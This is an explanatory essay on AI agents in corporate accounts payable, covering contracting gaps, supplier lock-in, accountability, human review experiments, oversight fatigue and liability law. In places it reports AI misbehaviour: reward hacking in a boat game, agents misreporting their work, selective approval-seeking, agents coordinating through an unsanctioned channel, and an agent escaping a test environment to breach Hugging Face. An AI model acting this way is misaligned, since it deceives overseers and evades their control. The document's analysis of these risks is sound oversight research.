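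The two forecasts differ partly because Brynjolfsson and Hitzig focus on knowledge that stays useful once a company has recorded it, while Klein and Wieczorek focus on knowledge that goes out of date. An accounts-payable department uses both. One supplier's habit of billing freight separately may last for years and matters only to that supplier's customers, so headquarters has good reason to record it. New kinds of fraud appear constantly and affect every company, so a specialist may keep up with them more cheaply. The manufacturer could centralize the first kind of knowledge and buy the second.

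"Larger" can refer to sales or to headcount. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite research in which firms that invested heavily in information technology grew mainly in sales rather than in headcount. A company with an AI-first hiring rule might sell more while employing fewer people and making more of its decisions at headquarters.

### What fills the gaps in an instruction

Whoever directs the agent cannot foresee everything that will come up. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue that the rewards developers use to train AI systems have gaps for much the same reasons that contracts do. Nobody can think of every case, covering more cases costs money, and some of what people want is hard to measure. OpenAI once rewarded an AI system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle the targets that earned points without finishing the race.

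A person's employment contract has gaps too, but legal and social consequences help to fill them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use the example of a worker paid for each box she carries across a room. If somebody puts a vase in her way, she walks around it, although her contract doesn't mention vases, because if she broke it she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. She also knows that a court would probably read the contract as if it included a duty to take care, which lawyers call an implied term. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase.

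A rule about vases would solve only part of the problem. If the boxes contained medical equipment that injured people needed urgently, most people would want the robot to hurry even if it broke the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore think an AI system must be able to work out what a community would condemn in a particular situation, and must count that condemnation against the action.

Language models have since learned from so much human writing that they can usually work out what to do about a vase, but local expectations are harder to infer. Suppose the head of accounts payable writes, "Clear the backlog by Friday." An agent may well infer that she doesn't want it to pay into unverified bank accounts. But unless somebody wrote it down, the agent can't know that she promised a struggling supplier on the phone that she would pay him first. An experienced clerk might have overheard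 the call, or might know to ask.

Measuring the agent's work can also widen the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on a result from contract theory that strong rewards for easily measured tasks can draw effort away from other tasks. An agent tuned to clear as many invoices as possible may neglect disputes with suppliers. The company might do better to reward speed less, even though speed is easiest to measure.

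The department head also shouldn't be reassured just because an agent often asks for her approval. In a more speculative part of their paper, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that a strategic AI system could ask mainly when it expects approval or when little is at stake, and proceed alone otherwise. She would learn more from the cases the agent did not refer to her.

### Renting from a supplier

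In Grossman and Hart's theory, the owner of an asset makes the decisions about it that instructions and contracts don't cover. But a company that rents an agent does not own the model, the trained system that produces the agent's behaviour. The supplier controls the model, while the company controls its own records, its instructions and the agent's access to its bank accounts.

| Decision | Employed clerk | Rented agent | Model on the company's own computers |
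|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Clerk and company bargain | Supplier sets it when the contract allows | Company pays for computing and upkeep |
| Behaviour | Company directs the clerk within agreed limits | Company writes instructions, supplier can change the model | Company can change both |
| Access | Either side can end the job | Supplier can withdraw the service when the contract allows | Company decides |

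Suppose the agent costs $100,000 a year and a rival offers an equally good one at the same price. Switching would cost $60,000, mostly for testing and for teaching the new agent two years of the clerks' corrections. If the company looks only one year ahead, its current supplier can raise the price to almost $160,000 before switching saves money. If the company had kept the corrections in a form any agent could use, switching might cost $10,000 and the supplier could charge only about $110,000.

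Suppliers complicate the argument that AI moves knowledge from local offices to headquarters. If a supplier's system stores the clerks' corrections and the company cannot take them elsewhere, the supplier may gain more control than headquarters. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model does not include such a supplier.

A change in an agent's behaviour may be harder to notice than a change in its price. The company might test an agent in the spring and find errors in 2% of invoices, but that rate may not hold for a new version that the supplier installs in the summer. Hadfield and Koh point out that developers train leading models in considerable secrecy, so outsiders don't know what goes into them. A contract can require notice of new versions and continued access to the old one for a year, but, like the coal contract that did not mention ash, it cannot list every change that might matter.

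A supplier withdrawing access to an agent is also different from a clerk resigning. Clerks rarely all resign at once, but a supplier that ends its service stops every copy of the agent at the same time.

Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform provides much as a bowling alley lends out shoes. The manufacturer's accounting software, for example, might come with a bowling-shoe agent. This agent would be easy to set up and could make full use of the software's data, but it might favour the software company's other products and would be hard to take elsewhere. An agent the manufacturer chose itself would be easier to move, but the software company could slow it down or restrict its access.

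Platforms already try to keep some agents out through lawsuits, technical rules for automated visitors and stricter terms of service. Shahidi and colleagues cite a July 2025 trade report that Shopify had quietly set limits on AI agents that buy from its merchants' sites. They do not describe an employer that replaced staff with agents and then faced a higher price or lost access, so the danger of either happening to an accounts-payable department is still an inference from theory and from how platforms treat other users.

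Competition may limit what suppliers can charge for AI agents. Suppliers can copy software at almost no cost, which makes it difficult to charge as much as scarce human experts do. Shahidi and colleagues leave open whether successful agent suppliers will need their own models. If they do, companies may have few suppliers to choose from, because training a leading model is very expensive.

The manufacturer could avoid much of this dependence by using an open-weight model, which it can download, modify and run itself. This is roughly like the power plant's owner buying the coal mine. Such a model may be less capable than the best rented ones, but it may be good enough for routine invoices. The company would also need people to run, test and repair it. Under an AI-first hiring rule, their manager would have to show that AI could not do that work before hiring them.

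### When the work moves and the responsibility stays

A company can hand work to an outside agent and remain responsible for the result. In *Redrawing the AI Map*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) make this central to their theory of which work companies will buy from outside. (Muzaffar works at the company Ensi.ai.) They argue that the boundary of execution, which separates work done inside the company from work done outside, can differ from the boundary of accountability, which marks who keeps the evidence, reviews the result, signs it off and must defend it later.

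Cheaper coordination moves the first boundary outwards. Whether the second can follow depends on the cost of verifying the result and on whether a contract, insurance or professional rules allow responsibility to pass to someone else. These obstacles are separate. Even when every citation in a brief has been correctly checked, a lawyer may still be responsible for filing it.

Hydari and Muzaffar apply these tests to each piece of work rather than to a whole company, and derive three strategies. The examples here come from accounts payable.

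| Kind of work | Strategy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to verify, and responsibility can move | **Component:** buy it as a separate service | Reading the totals on invoices |
| Costly to verify, or responsibility cannot move | **Integrated:** keep evidence, review and sign-off inside | Approving a supplier's new bank account |
| A mixture of both | **Dual-track:** buy the separable parts and keep the core | Running the whole department |

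Under the integrated strategy, a company can still use an outside agent, for example to compare the signature on a supplier's letter with older ones and search for warnings about the new bank. The company itself would keep the letter, the agent's findings and a record of who approved the change. Hydari and Muzaffar call such records and routines accountability assets, because they let the company defend a result afterwards. A competitor could perhaps buy an equally capable agent in a day, but it would need several years to build up a comparable record of approvals.

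A company that moves the work out without keeping these assets builds up what they call rule debt. In an ordinary accounting system, a rule such as "two people must approve payments over $50,000" has an owner and a history. People who work with agents can create rules just by typing an instruction. If four clerks each add one a week, the agent will have 200 rules after 50 weeks. One clerk might tell it to skip the delivery check for a trusted supplier, and another might tell it never to skip that check. Nobody has tested the rules together or compared them with company policy, and the company may discover the conflict only when an auditor asks why it paid for goods that never arrived.

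These boundaries can move again. In the United States, automated investment advice grew within the existing rules for registered advisers, after staff at the securities regulator explained what they expected of it. Better tests, certification or insurance could likewise make it safe to outsource more accounts payable work. A serious failure could lead companies to bring work back in-house, and Hydari and Muzaffar expect companies to take back review and sign-off before they stop using the outside agent.

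So far, only illustrations from fields such as auditing, law and medicine support this theory. It is also open to the same complaint as Williamson's work on transaction costs, because if a company keeps a task inside, one can always say afterwards that verification must have been expensive. A fair test would first measure the cost of verification and the scope for transferring responsibility, and then see which tasks companies hand over.

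Klein and Wieczorek reach a similar idea from their forecast of smaller firms. They count the expected cost of mistakes as part of an agent's running cost, and cheaper computing does not by itself reduce that part. If a $500,000 payment has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going to a fraudster, the expected loss is $50, even if the agent processed it for a cent. They expect some mid-sized firms to survive as "trust boutiques", which charge for taking responsibility for results that other companies' agents produce. Such a firm would need far fewer people than one that did the work itself.

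The head of accounts payable could use this to argue for hiring a clerk, even if she agrees that the agent can process bank-account changes well. Under Lütke's test, which is whether the team can get its results using AI, that would seem to rule out a hire. But if the supplier can alter the agent and the manufacturer still has to defend each payment, somebody at the manufacturer must know enough to refuse one, and the clerk could do that.

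## Whether people still check the work and who answers for errors

A clerk who can refuse a payment protects the manufacturer only if she notices a problem with it. Researchers have begun to measure how carefully people check work they believe came from an AI agent. In one large experiment, the agent's job title seemed to affect how carefully people checked, but only in some companies.

### The same documents under three labels

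For *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. Of these, 23% said their company listed AI agents on its organization chart or on a chart of who handles which work. The paper describes an imaginary AI employee, "Heath Ledger", whose job is much like that of the manufacturer's agent. Heath Ledger takes in invoices, matches them with purchase orders and recommends whether to pay, but a human manager has to approve each payment. Wiles and colleagues wanted to know whether that manager would check the work differently if the company called the same software a tool.

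About a week later, 857 of the managers came back for an experiment, and 813 passed an attention check and were included in the final sample. They had 20 minutes to review five documents containing deliberate errors. Finance managers reviewed budget reports and HR managers reviewed job descriptions. The researchers randomly varied only the introduction. One group read that they had used an AI tool to write the drafts, another that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee that reported to them, and a third that the drafts came from Alex, a human employee.

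The main measure of accuracy, called F1, combines two shares. Recall (*R*) is the share of the errors that a manager found, and precision (*P*) is the share of her flags that marked real errors:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

A manager who flags five items and catches four of ten errors has a recall of 0.4, a precision of 0.8 and an F1 score of about 0.53.

Calling the author an AI employee instead of an AI tool made no statistically significant difference to any main outcome across all 813 managers, but it did among those whose companies already had agents on an organization chart. For this subgroup, the table gives the averages under the tool label and the averages after adding the estimated effect of the AI employee label.

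| Managers at companies with agents on a chart | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (F1) | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Share of errors found | 37% | 30% |
| Share asking for a second review when it could cost them | 50% | 72% |
| Responsibility they assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Responsibility they assigned to the AI system | 19% | 27% |

Accuracy was therefore about 16% lower, and requests for a second review were about 44% higher. Almost everyone asked for a second review when they had nothing to lose by asking, so Wiles and colleagues also offered one that put reward tickets at stake. A manager who asked for it gained three tickets if she had found fewer than half of the errors, and lost three if she had found more.

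In *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* (Dunham, 2026), Wiles explains the result by comparing the agent to a spreadsheet. People who find a mistake in a spreadsheet think they made it themselves, but if they started calling the spreadsheet Steve, they might come to believe that Steve had made it. Krass reports a similar case in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, where a manager at one company described colleagues asking why Kevin, an AI agent, had made a mistake.

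These detailed figures come from a draft of March 2026. Wiles and colleagues published a revised version on 1 July, and Dunham reports the same 16% decline from it. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a summary of an article by members of the research team, gives 18% fewer errors found. The two figures probably measure different things, since 16% is the decline in F1, while the draft's rounded figures imply that the share of errors found fell by 19%. More seriously, BCG's summary doesn't mention the subgroup, so a reader would think the label affected managers in general.

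### How far to trust the result

The subgroup is small. If the managers who returned were typical of the survey, about 187 of them worked at companies with agents on a chart, or roughly 62 for each label, and some of those submitted nothing the researchers could score. The label's estimated effect on F1 was 0.084 worse at these companies than at the others (95% confidence interval about 0.01 to 0.16), so the real difference could be trivial or nearly twice the estimate. The evidence for more second reviews is stronger, while the evidence that managers shifted blame to the AI system is weaker and falls short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

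Wiles and colleagues randomized the label but could not randomize where managers worked. Companies with agents on their org charts tended to be larger, and their managers were more junior. Splitting the sample by company size, industry or how often managers used AI did not produce the same pattern, so those explanations are less likely. Some other difference between the companies, such as a habit of relying on second reviewers, could still be responsible.

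The introductions differed in time in use as well as job title. Managers in the tool group read that they had "recently started using" the tool, whereas ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. A manager might reasonably check a new tool more closely than a colleague of six months. To separate the effect of the job title from that of time in use, researchers would need to repeat the experiment with a tool that the manager had also used for six months.

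Wiles told Dunham that managers who asked for a second review were "kicking it down the road." According to the draft, though, asking for help was usually the right decision, because most managers in the subgroup had probably missed more than half of the errors. About half decided correctly whether to ask under the tool label, compared with about two-thirds under the AI employee label.

More second reviews could make up for the weaker first ones. Suppose the documents contain 100 errors. With the tool label, managers find 37, and half of the managers ask for a second review. If the second reviewer finds 37% of the remaining errors, the two reviews catch about 49 in total. With the AI employee label, managers find only 30, but 72% ask for a second review, so the total is still about 49. The AI employee label would then take more of reviewers' time without letting more errors through. If the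 second reviewers were also less careful and found only 30% of the remaining errors, the total would fall to about 45.

Managers missed many errors under every label. Across all companies, those in the tool group found only 41%. The 20-minute limit is partly responsible, and errors in invoices may be easier to find than errors in budgets and job descriptions. But if a clerk caught no more than 41% of the errors in the manufacturer's invoices, a $4 check would usually cost more than the losses it prevented. The head of accounts payable should therefore worry more about how many errors her reviewers catch than about what she calls the agent.

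### How people oversee agents at work

In an experiment, people know that they are supposed to look for errors. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) examines what people do at work, using interviews with 17 software developers who regularly used agents. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

The developers put a lot of effort into oversight before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, and agreed on a plan with it. They rarely watched it work. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was because the developers split large jobs into small ones, which the agent finished quickly. The developers did most of their checking afterwards, and found it tiring because each time they asked for a correction, they had to reread everything in case the agent had changed something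 else.

To save time, the developers relied on four shortcuts. Each has a likely equivalent in accounts payable.

| What developers did | What a clerk might do | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the work by the agent's plan | Read the agent's memo instead of the invoice | The memo does not describe what the agent did |
| Treated passing tests as proof | Treat a match with the purchase order as proof | A fraudster has copied a real order number |
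| Skimmed | Glance at the total | A false bank account leaves the total unchanged |
| Trusted the agent on unfamiliar subjects | Accept its reading of a foreign tax form | Nobody in the department can recognize the mistake |

Some developers still read every line of code that would become part of a larger system, and let the agent "run wild" only on demonstrations. That is a sensible way to use limited attention if people can tell in advance which work is important. But this evidence comes from interviews with 17 heavy users in the summer of 2025, mostly about small tasks, so it can't establish how common these habits are. Agents now work on much longer tasks, which makes it harder to get by without watching them.

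The first shortcut looks particularly risky. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for complaints about how agents had carried out delegated work. It found 6,623 failures. About 10% involved an agent reporting something it had not done, as when one user's agent reported updating 15 files but had updated 14. About 12% involved an agent departing from the agreed or expected course. These are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often agents fail, but they do show that an agent's own report is poor evidence of what it did.

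Mittal and colleagues then asked 73 experienced users to rate different kinds of failure. Users tended to expect the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice (the correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61). They rated an agent getting around a security control among the most serious failures, while an agent asking permission too often was annoying but obvious. Part of this pattern may come from users imagining failures they had never experienced, which they rated as both more serious and harder to notice.

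The same study gives a reason not to rely on clerks' memories. When asked to recall a time an agent had let them down, only 36 of the 73 people described a specific failure of the kind the researchers meant. When they read examples, each kind of failure on the list had happened to at least one of them. If the head of accounts payable asks her clerks whether they have had trouble with the agent, she will probably hear about only some of it. She would learn more by showing them a list of possible failures.

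### How much one person can check

Even a conscientious reviewer has only so many minutes. If an experienced clerk works for eight hours and spends three minutes on each invoice, she can check

480 / 3 = 160

invoices a day, or 16% of the department's 1,000. Checking them all would take just over six reviewers.

In practice she would check fewer, because she takes breaks and has to sort out the problems she finds. Suppose she loses an hour to breaks and meetings, 2% of invoices contain an error, and resolving each error takes 20 minutes. If she recognizes every error, her average time per invoice rises to 3.4 minutes and she checks about 124 a day.

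Besides lacking time, the clerk may miss errors in the invoices she does check. At an error rate of 2%, the day's 1,000 invoices contain 20 errors, and a random sample of 160 invoices contains about three. If she recognizes 41% of errors, as the managers in the tool group did, she catches one or two and the other 18 or 19 go through. If software first directs her to the riskiest 100 invoices, and these contain 14 of the errors as in the earlier example, she catches about six. Better selection helps her more than working faster would, but most of the errors still go through.

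*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) asks how many agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. The number depends on how much of the agents' work the expert reads. If each agent handles 250 invoices a day, a clerk who checks 10% of them has time for six agents, while one who checks 2% has time for 32. A company can therefore announce almost any ratio of agents to reviewers and still say that a human oversees every agent. It would be more informative to report the share of work that reviewers read and the share of errors in it that they catch.

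Checking each agent separately can also miss what several agents do together. In August 2026, METR, an independent evaluator, found that agents at OpenAI had coordinated through an unsanctioned channel. If the manufacturer wants one agent's approval to count as a check on another's work, it should also control how the two can communicate.

### Whether checking makes people worse at it

These calculations assume that the clerk reads her last invoice as carefully as her first. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (August 2026) argue that this is unrealistic because "oversight degrades the overseer." An agent produces more than a person can follow and keeps asking for approval. Most requests are fine, so the clerk gets used to saying yes, pays less attention, and is badly prepared for the rare request she should refuse. Over a longer period, she may also lose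 the skills she needs to judge the work.

Mitchell and colleagues add that weak checking could affect the agents themselves, because developers often train and evaluate AI systems using people's reactions. If a tired clerk approves confident, easy-to-skim memos more quickly, and the developer counts each approval as a success, training will favour such memos whether or not the payments are correct. The next clerk then has even less reason to look closely. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as possible even if nobody intends it, but they do not demonstrate it in a working system.

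The paper only reviews existing research. Some of its evidence about agents comes from the interview study of 17 developers, which Passi also co-wrote, so the two are not independent. The evidence from older kinds of automation is more extensive, but it may not apply to agents, because a pilot watching instruments does a different job from a clerk approving invoices.

One objection is that people will learn when to trust agents, as they did with search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people pages to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorize actions whose consequences they have to foresee. They also expect agents to improve faster than people can adjust. The ratings that Mittal and colleagues collected partly support the objection, because users who had experienced a failure thought it was easier to notice than users who had only imagined it did. Experience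 may therefore help, but mostly with failures that people eventually discover.

A company can measure its reviewers' attention by adding known errors to the agent's work and counting how many they catch, one of the methods Mitchell and colleagues recommend. It needs to add a fair number of errors for a precise estimate. If a clerk catches 8 out of 20 false invoices, her true rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 64%. If she catches 40 out of 100, the range narrows to between about 30% and 50%. The company would also have to make sure that it never pays the false invoices.

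Planting known errors could also help with pay. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research in which the pay needed to keep people checking rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. Suppose a clerk values the effort of reading an invoice carefully at 10 cents, and her employer pays a bonus for each error she finds. If 2% of invoices contain an error and careful reading finds them all, she needs at least $5 per error to make checking worthwhile. If a better agent cuts the error rate to 0.02%, she needs $500. The average cost to the employer is still 10 cents per invoice, but at 160 invoices a day she would now wait about 31 working days between bonuses. Most people would want extra pay to accept that uncertainty. If the company added false invoices to make up 2% of her work, she could keep earning $5 every few hours however reliable the agent became.

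Other remedies take up more of the reviewer's time. The company could ask her to record her own decision before she sees the agent's. This would stop her from just following the agent, but she would be doing the whole job again, which may be worthwhile for a new bank account but wasteful for a box of printer paper. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest rotating reviewers and tracking how long they spend on each case. They warn that tracking is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a company might start using the data to judge performance.

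### Nobody can discipline an agent

When an error gets through, someone usually bears the loss. The manufacturer can retrain or replace an agent, restrict its access or switch it off. DeBardeleben (2026) argues in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that none of these measures holds the agent accountable. A clerk tempted to approve a doubtful payment knows she could lose her job for it, which may stop her. An agent has no job to lose, so if its training or instructions favour finishing the batch, it may make a payment even when it predicts that the payment will cause trouble.

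Developers might one day build agents that care about their own future, so that the threat of punishment could deter them. DeBardeleben thinks this could backfire, because an agent that wanted to keep its position might hide its mistakes or resist being switched off. People and organizations therefore have to bear the consequences of agents' errors.

An incident in July 2026 shows why blaming the agent can be misleading. During a security test at OpenAI, an agent escaped from its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days, and no person had directed each one. But OpenAI's staff had told the agent to find advanced ways of breaking into systems, reduced its tendency to refuse, and relied on barriers that failed. Saying that the agent "went rogue" leaves out these decisions,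 which people could have made differently.

Courts can hold the airline or the manufacturer responsible for a crash, so nobody expects an autopilot to answer for it. DeBardeleben partly agrees that the law already deals with errors by AI agents in this way, but points out that liability affects an agent only through what the organization does in advance. A manufacturer that fears a lawsuit has to put a payment limit, a log or a second approval in place before the agent acts. DeBardeleben mainly recommends that the system proposing an action never be the only one to approve and audit it.

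### The chatbot that promised a refund

*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small Canadian case, tested whether a company can deny responsibility for what its software tells a customer. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that customers could apply for the discount after buying a ticket. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

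In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected what it understood to be Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot's answers were accurate. Another page on the site gave the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have known which page to believe. It ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

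The decision came from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts. The chatbot only gave information, while an agent can also make payments and agree to terms. But if a company cannot avoid responsibility for a chatbot's wrong answer, it will probably find it at least as hard to avoid responsibility for the actions of an agent it has authorized to spend money.

For many invoice errors, the supplier can rely on existing law. If the agent sends a payment to the wrong account, the manufacturer will usually still owe the supplier for the goods. It is harder to say whether the manufacturer can recover its loss from the agent's vendor. Suppose the manufacturer pays $100,000 a year for the agent, and the contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees. If the agent sends $500,000 to a fraudster and nobody can get the money back, the manufacturer bears at least $400,000 of the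 loss, even if it can prove that the agent was faulty.

### Where the law of agency runs out

Courts have long dealt with people who act on behalf of others, such as an employee who signs a contract for her company. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) argues that the rules for these cases, called agency law, help to identify the problems with AI agents but do not fully solve them. A legal agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, under that party's control, and who owes that party duties, including loyalty. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot accept such duties, and nobody can sue it for breaking them.

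Kolt doubts that the usual ways of controlling human agents will work on AI agents. An employer can reward good work, monitor it and enforce the agreement when something goes wrong. Rewards may have little effect on a system with no use for money. Monitoring becomes difficult when nobody can tell how the agent reached a decision, or when it makes thousands of decisions while a reviewer reads a few dozen. The employer has to enforce the agreement through the people and companies around the agent.

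Employers may also not be liable for an AI agent's mistakes in the way they are for an employee's. If a clerk carelessly pays the wrong supplier in the course of her job, the law can generally hold her employer liable, even if the employer did nothing wrong. It is not obvious what carelessness would mean for software, so an injured party may have to show that the company itself was careless in how it chose, tested or supervised the agent. The tribunal in Moffatt's case found that the company had been careless, but this will be harder to show where the evidence consists of a supplier's private test results. Strict liability would close this gap, because nobody would have to prove carelessness.

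Kolt gives the example of telling an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify when the agent must ask permission, what it has to disclose or whether it may pass work to other agents. Passing work on may make it hard to find out who made an error, for example if a manufacturer's agent hires a translation agent that misreads a foreign invoice. Kolt wants new legal and technical systems that make agents' activities more visible and settle who is liable for them.

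### What European law asks of a reviewer

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the companies that build AI systems and those that use them, which it calls deployers. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" uses. Developers must design systems for these uses so that people can understand their limits, watch for problems, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. They must also help reviewers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine suggests. Deployers must follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

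When the EU passed the Act in 2024, it set 2 August 2026 as the start of these duties for most high-risk uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Parliament and the member states backed a delay in spring 2026.

Processing suppliers' invoices is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so these duties would probably not apply to the agent in accounts payable, whatever the date. The list does cover AI systems that screen applicants for the clerk's job or monitor how well the clerks work. A company that used AI to test its reviewers' attention could therefore face stricter rules for that system than for the agent they review.

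The requirement that reviewers have authority and support demands more than putting a person in the process, but the law sets no minimum time per decision or maximum number of decisions per reviewer. Mitchell and colleagues complain that governance rules in general list what overseers must be able to do and say little about whether they realistically can. A company could train a clerk well, give her the right to stop any of 1,000 payments, and leave her only enough time to look at 160.

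### Putting a person's name on each agent

Wiles concludes from the experiment that a specific person should be responsible if an agent does something wrong. "Every agent is owned by a person," she told Dunham. The company would decide who that person is before the agent starts work, so that nobody can later blame the agent.

Some researchers would extend the idea beyond a single company. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) discusses giving agents identifiers so that others could tell which agent they were dealing with and who was behind it. A public register could work like car registration. A supplier who received a suspicious message from an agent could look up its identifier and find the company and the person responsible, though the register would probably leave out private details such as home addresses.

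A register would need regular maintenance. Software can copy an agent in seconds, agents can pass work to other agents, and the supplier can change the model without changing its name. Registering every temporary copy would take the manufacturer more time than processing invoices. Registering each standing role, with its permissions, spending limit and owner, would be more practical, with the owner responsible for every copy of the agent and any other agents it brings in. The manufacturer would also have to update the entry when the owner left the company.

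Naming someone as responsible is easy, however, and does not give them any control. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* observes that many organizations have named an executive responsible for AI governance, and that this has less effect than one might think. In a Deloitte survey it cites, only 5% of more than 9,000 business and HR leaders thought they were leading on AI and decision-making.

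The person named as responsible may be blamed for errors she could not have prevented. Suppose the manufacturer makes its one reviewer responsible for all 1,000 daily invoices, but she has time to check only 160. The other 840 contain about 17 errors on an average day, and she will have to answer for all of them without having seen them. She can't catch these errors even if she fears punishment, but that fear may lead her to approve everything quickly and keep a record showing that she did.

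The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human nearest to an automated system can take the blame and protect the company and its technology. After one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but they also criticized Uber for failing to guard against the inattention that people are prone to when they supervise automation.

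Holding people responsible for decisions they control would be fairer and probably more effective. The clerk can answer for the 160 invoices she checked, but whoever set the agent's spending limit and decided how many reviewers to employ should answer for the other 840. In many companies that would be the head of accounts payable, because she can lower the limit or send riskier payments to a person. But if her bonus depends on how many invoices the department clears, she has a reason to do neither, so somebody without that incentive should be able to overrule her.

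Under an AI-first hiring rule, the agent's registered owner may not control the number of reviewers either. She could know that one clerk can check only 16% of the agent's work and still have to prove that AI could not do the checking before she could hire a second clerk. If senior management refuses the hire, it has decided how much of the agent's work people will check, and it should be listed on the register with her.

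## Whether firms keep people able to judge

When senior management refuses to hire a second reviewer, the department also loses the experienced reviewer she would have become. Suppose the manufacturer has grown and now employs 20 people who can review the agent's work. Each year 10% of them retire or find other jobs, and under the AI-first hiring rule the company approves no replacements. After *t* years it has

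20 × 0.9ᵗ

reviewers left, or about 12 after five years and 7 after ten. It has dismissed nobody.

Hiring one person a year would leave about 16 reviewers after five years and 13 or 14 after ten, even if each new hire could review from the first day. The department needs two hires a year to stay at 20 reviewers.

The head of accounts payable may not notice the problem for some time, because the people who stay gain experience and the average reviewer improves while the team shrinks. After two years she still has 16 reviewers, and a request for a 17th looks no more urgent than any other. If the company changes its mind after ten years, it will need 13 new reviewers, and the seven who remain will have to train them while keeping up with the agent.

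### The junior work that trained the experts

In the model of checking costs by Catalini and colleagues, experienced people check faster. They treat experience as a stock that people build up through work and that shrinks as skills fade or go out of date. Agents that take over junior work cut off the supply, which they call the missing junior loop. The yearly change in the stock is

δ*T*^γ (*P* + σ*Q*)^(1−γ) − *dS*.

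Here *S* is the stock of experience and *d* is the share of it lost each year. *T* is time spent in education, *P* is time spent on real work, and *Q* is time spent on simulated cases. An hour of simulation counts as σ hours of real work, with σ between 0 and 1. The number γ measures how much of the skill comes from theory, and δ only sets the scale.

Because the formula multiplies education by practice, neither can fully replace the other. With no practice, people build up no new experience, however long they study. Suppose agents take over 90% of the work that trainees used to practise on, and the company offers no simulations. If γ is 0.4, new experience builds up at a quarter of the old rate. If γ is 0.8, as it might be in a very theoretical job, it builds up at 63% of the old rate.

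Catalini and colleagues chose this formula rather than estimating it from data, so the exact figures mean little, but the idea behind it is plausible. A clerk who has matched thousands of ordinary invoices can spot an odd one, and a trainee who sits beside her learns which details she ignores.

However, some junior work teaches very little. Copying totals from paper into a form may be useful training for a month, but a trainee could do it for another two years without learning more. If agents take over only the work that teaches little, the department loses some cheap labour but hardly any future skill. The formula counts every hour of practice equally, so a company cannot use it to decide which tasks to keep for trainees.

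### Experts who train their replacements

Catalini and colleagues call their other mechanism the codifier's curse. Whenever an expert corrects an agent, she produces an example that developers can use to train the next version. In the model, the more time experts spend on verification, the more of their knowledge companies capture this way. For example, once a senior clerk has settled an unusual dispute and the software has logged her reasons, an agent can handle a kind of case that only a senior clerk could settle before.

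Refusing to explain her decisions may not help the clerk. Suppose the company offers each of ten senior clerks $5,000 to write down how they handle disputes. One good set of notes is enough to train the agent, which will then reduce each clerk's future earnings by $20,000. A clerk who thinks at least one of the others will accept expects to lose the $20,000 whatever she does, so refusing only costs her the $5,000. If all ten accept, each is $15,000 worse off than if all had refused.

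Codifying knowledge can also help preserve it. The same notes could teach a new clerk in weeks what her predecessors took years to work out, provided the company hires one. But the notes cover only past disputes, so when suppliers change their systems or fraudsters invent new tricks, someone still has to recognize the first case. The curse is most serious for experts whose work is repetitive, who are also the ones a company can most safely do without.

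### Relying on other companies to train people

A manufacturer that trains nobody could still hire experienced reviewers from elsewhere. Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, examine what happens when many employers can do this. In their model, juniors do some of the work and learn from it, and a share *q* of them become able to do senior work each year. The number of seniors stays steady only if promotions match departures, which requires

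juniors / seniors = *d*(senior) / (*q*(1 − *d*(junior))),

where the two *d*s are the shares of seniors and juniors who leave each year. If 10% of seniors and 20% of juniors leave, and 10% of juniors learn enough each year, 20 seniors need 25 juniors behind them.

This ratio does not depend on productivity. If AI only makes people faster, companies may end up smaller, but in the long run they still need as many juniors per senior. The ratio falls permanently only if AI helps juniors learn faster. If AI doubles *q* to 20%, 12 or 13 juniors are enough.

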